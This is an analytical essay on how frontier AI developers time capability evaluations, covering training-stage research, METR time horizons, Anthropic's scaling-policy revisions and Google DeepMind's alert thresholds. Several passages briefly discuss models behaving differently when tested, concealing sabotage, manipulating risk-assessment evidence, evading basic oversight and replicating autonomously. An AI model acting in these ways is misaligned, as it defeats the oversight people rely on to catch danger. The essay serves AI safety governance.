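| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to focus on the previous word |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads began to find earlier uses of the current word and predict what had followed it |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The heads that developed in the third and fourth stages had begun to work together in the second, before the model's answers showed any effect. In principle, a developer could use a signal like that as an early warning. But Hoogland and colleagues had to interpret each stage themselves, and they could not explain the last one. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses the same five stages, still lists the last stage's main change as undetermined. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other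 model designs or training data would.

Researchers using different measures have found that larger models go through regular phases. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the models' predictions mostly followed how common each word is. They then followed pairs of words and, later, longer sequences. The order was the same in three architectures. Word frequency, short sequences and similarity of meaning accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions, but the rest may include much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

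*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how many independent directions a model uses to represent text internally. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, this number fell sharply at the start of training, then grew two- or threefold, and then shrank again as the model concentrated on the most useful directions. Accuracy on trivia questions improved mainly during this last phase. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed these changes. Li and colleagues add that expansion and contraction might recur with longer training, so a developer could not treat the last phase as a sign that the model had stopped developing.

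Regular phases seem to occur in models with far more than 3 million parameters, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020, almost 15 times as many as the largest model in these studies. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient in large models, but they have mostly waited until after training to match its changes to known events, and nobody has predicted a transition before it happened. A developer that wanted to act on these stages would need to predict them and know which one brings a dangerous ability, but the stages found so far concern the prediction of words.

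### What changes after training ends

Post-training can raise some abilities and lower others. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers made models better at questions like the examples but less reliable on other questions. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, brought the models closer to the training goal but made their answers less varied.

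People can also improve a finished model with better prompts or tools. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed several kinds of improvement, including web browsing, prompting methods, scaffolding and choosing the best of several answers. They converted each into a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

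A developer might judge that a model would need five times its training computation to become dangerous, but on some tasks a user with a small fraction of the developer's budget could close that gap. Multiplying two fivefold gains into a twenty-fivefold one would be wrong, because different improvements help with different tasks. The review is from 2023, so its figures leave out most of what developers have since learned about training models to reason.

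Longer reasoning can have a much larger effect on some tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to look up a series of words and keep a running total. The models didn't need outside knowledge or a plan of their own. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps at once. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could complete more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Because the task is artificially simple, the results show how reliably models carry out a plan, but not whether they could devise one.

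The models without reasoning became less accurate as they repeated a task, whereas people usually improve. When the researchers inserted mistakes into a model's record of earlier steps, the model made more mistakes later, and larger models had the same weakness. The formula *p*^*L* assumes constant accuracy, so it overstates how well such models do on long tasks. Models that reasoned first did not lose accuracy in this way. A tester who switched off a model's reasoning to save money could therefore place the model at a much earlier capability stage than it has reached.

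Testers cannot reliably estimate the gains from fine-tuning and prompting by testing a smaller model. Wei and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon got instruction tuning to work in smaller models of a different design, so these sizes are not fixed.

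### How fast the leading models improve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks improvement from one model to the next. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's success to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. For GPT-5, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures how long people take rather than how long GPT-5 works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

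METR originally found that the time horizon of leading models doubled every seven months, as Sinha and colleagues note. In January 2026 it revised its test tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number expected to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. A forum summary, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That raises the implied growth in the horizon from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The measured pace of AI development therefore depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it.

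Such growth can be almost invisible on short tasks. If every error ruins a task and accuracy is constant, the number of steps that a model completes half the time is

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

If errors are independent, a system with a per-step accuracy of 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps without error. At 0.995 the length rises to 138 steps, and at 0.9975 to 277, so it roughly doubles each time the error rate halves. On a test of 100 single steps, improving from 0.99 to 0.9975 would add less than one correct answer on average.

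METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR had measured a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. At a doubling time of 131 days, that horizon would take about seven months to reach 16 hours. METR posted its results for the two models less than five months apart, although the delay between a release and a posted result varies.

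The models continued to improve after the test could no longer measure by how much. Binet and Simon had the same difficulty with pupils who passed everything on a scale that ended at age thirteen. A fixed threshold of four hours, for example, would still work, because a model at the top of the scale has clearly passed it. But testers could not apply a threshold based on improvement over the previous model, because they could no longer measure that improvement. METR's figures also describe mostly technical tasks with clear instructions, and METR expects time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

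### Comparison with human development

Human development offers some support for stage-indexed thresholds, but much of that support depends on facts about children that are not true of AI systems. Psychologists can set norms because they can test hundreds of children of each age. Developers rarely train the same frontier model more than once, and Zhao and colleagues describe doing so many times as prohibitively expensive. Pythia is unusual in having ten runs at each size, but ten is still too few to set norms. If 75% of models have an ability by a certain step, an estimate of that share from ten runs has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Developers therefore can't set milestones for models as the CDC did for children, which counts against any threshold defined by what is typical at a stage.

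AI systems improve quickly, which is a reason to let the timing of tests depend on progress. Human IQ norms take a decade to drift by two or three points. At the growth rate METR reports, a developer that tested its newest model every six months would find the horizon 2.6 times as long at each test. An evaluation usually takes METR one to two weeks, during which the horizon grows by 4 to 8% on trend, so the main delay comes from long intervals between tests and from designing harder tasks.

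The order in which abilities appear gives mixed support for stage-based thresholds. Michaelov and colleagues found that language models seem to learn common words and short sequences before longer ones, and a developer could use that order to choose tests for a half-trained model. But when Baherwani and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task with 16 independent parts, models with different random seeds learned the parts in different orders. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which examines how models come to follow situations and other people's beliefs, found that neither model size nor the amount of training text was sufficient alone to produce these abilities. Defining a stage by either one would therefore be misleading.

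AI models' moral reasoning does not fit the human developmental sequence well. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles, that people move through gradually, if at all. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared 13 models of different sizes and found virtually all their answers at the top two stages. It tested finished models, which might have passed through earlier stages during training. Even so, a developer that gave models more freedom once they showed "adult" moral reasoning would have given it to nearly all of them.

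Children seldom lose an ability permanently as they grow up, but a model can lose one in the next round of training. Hoogland and colleagues saw this in a second, even smaller model, which became worse at unusual inputs late in training while improving on typical ones. This undermines any rule that treats a stage as permanent, including one that relaxes safeguards for good after a reassuring test. However, a developer that has kept an earlier copy can return to it if a new version turns out to be dangerous.

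Doctors must screen every child, but one evaluation of a model covers every identical copy, so it is practical to test each version at several points before release. However, when a version crosses a threshold, all its copies cross it too. If outsiders can download the model, they can fine-tune their copies differently, and the developer's last test no longer describes those copies. Davidson and colleagues expect such improvements to be difficult to govern because so many people could make them.

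A system that recognises a test may behave differently during it than in ordinary use. This possibility undermines thresholds that depend on a system's stage of development whenever a low score leads to lighter safeguards.

Tools are the strongest reason not to rely on a model's age or lifecycle stage when setting evaluation thresholds. A finished model can gain a web browser, a longer reasoning budget or a better scaffold in an afternoon, without any change to its parameters. A developer that tests the model without its tools learns little about the system that people will use. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares training to the critical periods of childhood and reports that models become less able to acquire new abilities as training continues. This doesn't mean that a finished model needs less testing, because tools can still extend what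 it can do. A threshold can still depend on stage if the stage describes the whole system and a new tool counts as a reason to test again.

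## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the timing of tests to a system's growth and the strength of safeguards to its abilities. The company revised the policy eight times in less than three years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, was still in use in mid-November, and includes a changelog with reasons for most of the revisions. Anthropic made many of them because it could describe the abilities that worried it but could not measure how far a model was from having them.

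### Levels, intervals and a buffer

The first version defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with more capable models at ASL-3 needing stricter safeguards than those at ASL-2. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards would suit models several generations away. It promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. If it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

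Anthropic planned full tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a test would flag a model at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

A model that just avoids the alarm, with exactly a sixfold margin left, may have grown fourfold by the next test, leaving a factor of only 1.5. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better prompts or tools alone could use up that remaining factor. A time limit is therefore useful because it forces a new test even when nobody has trained a larger model.

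### What a year of use changed

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced several of these rules.

| 2023 rule | 2024 rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests every three months, or at a fourfold rise in effective compute | Every six months of post-training improvements, or at a fourfold rise | Teams were testing often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods |
| A sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results | Nobody could yet predict with confidence how large the buffer should be |
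| Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed often |
| 1% of compute spent on elicitation | As much effort as a real adversary would make | Specific methods go out of date |
| Autonomous replication triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more testing and faster preparation of safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability did not justify ASL-3 |

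Previously, a model passed if it stayed below the cut scores. The affirmative case required Anthropic to argue that the model was far from danger, so a low score on a weak test was no longer enough. But the change also made it harder for outsiders to know in advance which results would count as bad. Anthropic still described its capability thresholds in advance, as Gekker and colleagues recommend, but it no longer specified beforehand the tests that would decide whether a model had reached them.

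Autonomous replication is a system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had chosen it as a provisional trigger while it worked out which threats mattered. The company later made it a prompt for more testing, which turned it from a capability threshold into something closer to an alert threshold.

The update also redefined "ASL" to refer only to sets of safeguards and no longer to models. A model could therefore need ASL-3 safeguards for one ability and ASL-2 safeguards for everything else. This suits systems with uneven abilities, such as the agents that Shen and colleagues tested.

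### Four lapses

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and the entry for October 2024 lists four occasions in the first year when it fell short of the rules:

- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it considered better, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first.
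- Some tests left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or keeping the best of several attempts.
- It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk. That is easier to accept for the three-day delay than for the missing elicitation. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. An attacker who can recognise a success needs only one, so a tester who allows a single attempt could badly underestimate the danger. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began tracking such gaps.

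Anthropic's buffer relied on abilities improving smoothly with scale, and the company conceded that it might need quantitative predictions later. Zhao, Baherwani and their colleagues found abrupt jumps in small models, which gives some reason to doubt that improvement is smooth.

Anthropic responded to the late tests and the missing buffer by relaxing the requirements it had not met. Both changes have a reasonable technical justification, and a rule that nobody knows how to follow gives no protection. Still, after October 2024 the policy offered only a judgement that the distance from danger was large enough, instead of the measured distance promised in 2023.

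### A list of thresholds instead of levels

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests before reaching it. That promise made sense only if dangerous abilities would arrive in groups, so that a company could prepare for level four while working at level three. Anthropic had concluded that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

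The same update added a threshold for substantially helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it first had to meet it, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards later that month. The revision, which took effect on 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the people against whom ASL-3 security must protect. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the biological threat comes from many users getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees.

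### Why Anthropic struggled to clear Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

Anthropic's tests of biological weapons risk had led to a similar problem, which the company calls a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model can pass such tests without being much use to a real attacker, so the results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

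Anthropic responded to the uncertainty about AI research by doing some of what the threshold would have required, without declaring that a model had crossed it. For a model at AI R&D-4, the policy required a written case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered the models deployed by the summer of 2025, had already concluded that the risk of their contributing to a later catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not fully negligible.

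When a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, assuming that it has is a sensible policy. This becomes more burdensome as the required safeguards become harder to provide, and that burden was a large part of the reason for the rewrite that followed.

### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions tied each threshold to safeguards that Anthropic itself had to put in place. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

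Anthropic now carries out much of the policy through two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safeguards, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses how much danger remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. The policy no longer uses the fourfold compute interval, but Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

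Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action, governments were putting competitiveness ahead of safety, and no company could meet the requirements for the most capable models on its own. For the third reason, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions as "currently not possible". Anthropic decided against defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy because it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

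These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Pausing might then leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how much a pause would increase the danger from other developers. Suppose that Anthropic's models create a 1% chance of catastrophe and those of two competitors create 2% each, for a total of roughly 5%. If Anthropic pauses and its customers and staff move to the competitors, the risk from each competitor might rise to 2.6%, bringing the total to 5.2%. If it rose only to 2.2%, the total would fall to 4.4%. Anthropic's defence works in this example only if the risk from each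 competitor rises by more than half a percentage point, and the policy contains no estimate of the real increase.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay and made them depend on its competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has built such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may proceed without that argument once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
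- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary until it does.
- If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

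These commitments do not cover the case that the collective-action argument is about. If Anthropic has two close competitors and only one of them can make a strong safety argument, neither commitment to delay applies. The company says it remains free to pause anyway and would strongly consider doing so.

The capability threshold is still a fixed standard, but part of what happens when a model reaches it is now norm-referenced, because it depends on how Anthropic compares with other developers. The policy could require a delay for a model one year but not for an equally capable model the next. The policy does not define how many months make a lead "significant".

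### The dispute over broken commitments

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, objected that version 3.0 broke Anthropic's earlier commitments. The earlier wording supports him. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic now accepts that it made this promise without regard to what other developers did. It withdrew the promise because it expected to face a situation in which it would rather continue than pause, which is when such a promise matters most.

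In its defence, the company changed the rule openly, gave its reasons, and acted before its models reached the higher levels. It also points out that it always meant the policy to be a living document. That is a better justification for improving tests than for withdrawing a promise, since people outside the company may have relied on the promise when deciding how much regulation was necessary.

GovAI's assessment of the new version was mixed. It observes that regulation in California, New York and the European Union has built on company policies like this one, so a change to one can matter beyond the company. Anthropic describes such laws as requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A company that loosens its framework might still comply with such a law.

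Version 3.0 did give outsiders more to examine, and some have criticized Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed the August 2026 report's treatment of both the absolute risk and the risk that Anthropic adds to what others create, but complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, had not requested an external review of this report, though version 3.2 gave it the power to do so.

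### From "it cannot" to "it will not"

In 2023 Anthropic could argue that most models were safe by showing that they lacked a dangerous ability. It now expects that argument to change as models improve, and version 3.4 describes this change in the most detail for systems that might sabotage the work of the company running them.

While sabotage is only plausible, a fairly simple argument based on the model's limitations may be enough. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need evidence about its internal safeguards and about whether the model is inclined to deceive or sabotage. Once AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment, the developer also has to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

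Standards can tighten in this way even if a developer's tolerance for risk stays the same. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance of serious harm, and the harm happens only if the model is capable of causing it and the safeguards fail. If there is a 1% chance that the model is capable, the developer does not need to show anything about its safeguards. If the chance is 20%, it has to show that they would fail no more than 5% of the time. If the model is certainly capable, it has to show that they would fail no more than 1% of the time.

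The threshold for sabotage also depends on use. A model reaches it only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, along with some ability to act on its own and conceal what it does. A model could therefore reach the threshold without further training if Anthropic used it across its own research.

An argument based on safeguards needs continual checking, because safeguards can fail while the model stays the same. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it changed its earlier risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A finding that a weak model cannot do something does not go out of date this way unless someone improves the model or its tools.

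### Doubling the pace of AI progress

The threshold for AI research has changed more often than the others.

| Version | AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Fully automate entry-level AI research, or, at a higher level, dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Language that included compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
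| 3.1, April 2026 | Double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not merely the productivity of researchers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Double the pace, compared with both the expected pace without significant AI help and the fastest extended pace seen without it |

A model also meets the threshold in version 3.4 if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Version 3.4 no longer includes the entry-level threshold that Anthropic struggled to rule out for Opus 4.6, although the company says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

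Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified what doubled progress means because readers had found the original wording ambiguous. The footnote in version 3.4 gives an example in which computation grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubled progress would fit two such years of growth into one, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

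If AI improves only the algorithms and computation still grows threefold, 81-fold growth in a year requires the algorithms to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall well short of this, since Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

In the same example, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to rise fourfold at ninefold annual growth, but less than four months at 81-fold growth. A rule based on effective compute therefore requires more frequent tests as progress speeds up, unlike a rule based on the calendar. Six months between Risk Reports would allow effective compute to grow threefold at the slower pace and ninefold at the faster one, which is more than the old sixfold buffer.

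In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI does not meet the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that growth would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, but AI kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace relative to the slower trend, but progress would not have accelerated. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. The distinction is reasonable, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

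In version 3.3, Anthropic had similarly tried to match a threshold to the threat behind it, in this case new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The test in the current text is whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists, whom it would have to recruit if, for example, only the best AI models of 2023 were available. Fixing the comparison at one date keeps the standard from shifting as AI help becomes common, much as keeping the old norms would hold an IQ cutoff at the same level of ability.

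### A threshold crossed by forecast

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR examined a private version of the report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the figures in that version implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, this would mean roughly 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two.

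The evidence does not support such a fine distinction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's separate study of Anthropic in October found that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra interpreted that study as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though she had not seen the unredacted version.

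On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

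Acting on a forecast gives a company time to respond, which is also the purpose of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. Zinner points out that measurements of progress lag behind the research that produced it, so a company that waits for them could make a safety decision only after the work it should govern. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

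However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster, but accepted that secrecy makes METR's work harder to verify.

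It is also unclear which duties now apply. Version 3.4 requires external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model, but Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold without naming a model that had. It said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. The original policy would have required a developer in this position to pause if its safeguards were not ready. The current plan calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development and more alignment testing, with a delay only in the circumstances that depend on competitors.

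Anthropic has nevertheless slowed some of its work. Its chief executive, Amodei, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he supports slowing down enough to proceed safely. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

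The 14-day rule depends on lifecycle stage, since it restricts a model in its second week but not in its third. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute rises by about 18% in two weeks and 66% in six. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to employees', who would be better placed to check the dates and the classification of research.

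## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer in 2024 because nobody could say with confidence how large it should be. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still uses a buffer. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places an alert threshold below each of its most serious capability thresholds, so that a model gets closer scrutiny before it becomes dangerous. This version, 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was the newest on Google DeepMind's public list at the end of July, and the company still used its categories when it assessed the Gemini 4 Argon model in October.

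### Critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. For example, a model reaches the level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to add expected harm on a severe scale. Other levels cover cyberattacks, manipulation, and the acceleration and full automation of AI research.

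The acceleration level requires that people have already used the model to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates. Anthropic, by contrast, counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. An early alert is therefore especially important under Google's wording, because a model reaches the critical level only after the acceleration has begun.

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated for version 3.1) that these levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. One level is a lower threshold for weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, where a model can get around basic oversight and use details of its own deployment. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level.

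Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) included the stealth threshold in almost the same wording, but as an exploratory critical level. It is now a tracked level, so it no longer has an alert threshold, which the company defines only for critical levels. However, it now has explicit criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which the exploratory level lacked.

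### Which assessment comes when

The framework provides for a full assessment, a lighter check and a response to alerts:

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind carries out a critical capability assessment. This relies mainly on early warning evaluations, which test for particular dangerous abilities. Testers try to give the model the tools and extra computation that people are likely to combine with it after release.
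2. When a later round of post-training ends, the company typically makes a lighter check of whether the model has changed materially. It looks at the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may add short, automated versions of the early warning evaluations.
3. It repeats the full assessment if the new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk.
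4. If a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and the company draws up a response plan.

Both conditions in the third step must hold, so a large improvement in translation need not trigger a repeat. The second condition requires someone to judge which general improvements might also make an attack easier.

Google DeepMind used the lighter check even before it released Gemini 3 Pro. It ran its full set of weapons tests on a similar earlier version. It found no material change in the final version's abilities and ran only limited further weapons tests on that version. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the company built from Gemini 3 Pro, received a full evaluation. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%.

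Small private releases can go ahead without the full assessment, but only after an internal governance body decides that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a tracked or critical level.

### Different duties at different lifecycle stages

The capability thresholds stay the same throughout a model's lifecycle, but what Google DeepMind must do about them depends on how it uses the model.

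| Threshold reached | Further development | Internal use | External release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation) | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security, and safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| AI research and misalignment | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security, and acceptable remaining risk for high-risk uses | Adequate security, and acceptable remaining risk |

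High-risk internal uses include automating AI research and building the company's security infrastructure. For any critical level, the company must also support its judgement of the remaining risk with a safety case.

These differences follow from who could cause the harm. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. These measures do not constrain a model that might act on its own, so high-risk internal uses need a separate review.

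The timing of the full assessment suits misuse better than misalignment. The assessment is mandatory only before external release, and staff may use a model for months before that. The company says it also assesses models during development "as appropriate", and it promises periodic reviews of internal use once a model reaches the stealth threshold. But someone must test the model internally to discover that it has reached the threshold. Delaney and colleagues propose a risk report for each internal deployment of a substantially more capable model, which would close this gap.

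### How low the alert should be

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of that model and its tests, says the safety buffer is based on the assumption that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model the company develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. The company tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in ability. The framework doesn't specify the interval or the size of the buffer, and describes alert thresholds only as "marginally earlier" than critical levels.

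The following calculation is an illustration and does not use Google DeepMind's figures. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the developer tests every six months. It also sets aside one doubling for measurement error and for abilities that testers fail to bring out. If *D* is the danger line, *T* the time between tests, *d* the doubling time and *k* the number of doublings set aside, the alert belongs at

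*A* = *D* / 2^(*T*/*d* + *k*).

If the task length doubles every four months, it doubles 1.5 times in the six months between tests. Adding the doubling held in reserve gives 2.5, so the alert can be set at 40 / 2^2.5, or about 7 hours. A model that scores just under 7 hours might really manage 14, and six months of growth would then bring it to about 40. If the task length doubles every seven months, the alert can be set at about 11 hours.

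| Time between tests | Alert if ability doubles every 4 months | Alert if ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11.9 hours | 14.9 hours |
| 6 months | 7.1 hours | 11.0 hours |
| 12 months | 2.5 hours | 6.1 hours |

A developer that tests every three months can therefore set a higher alert threshold, even at the faster pace of progress, than one that tests every six months at the slower pace. Testing more often also reduces false alarms, as long as the tests are just as thorough.

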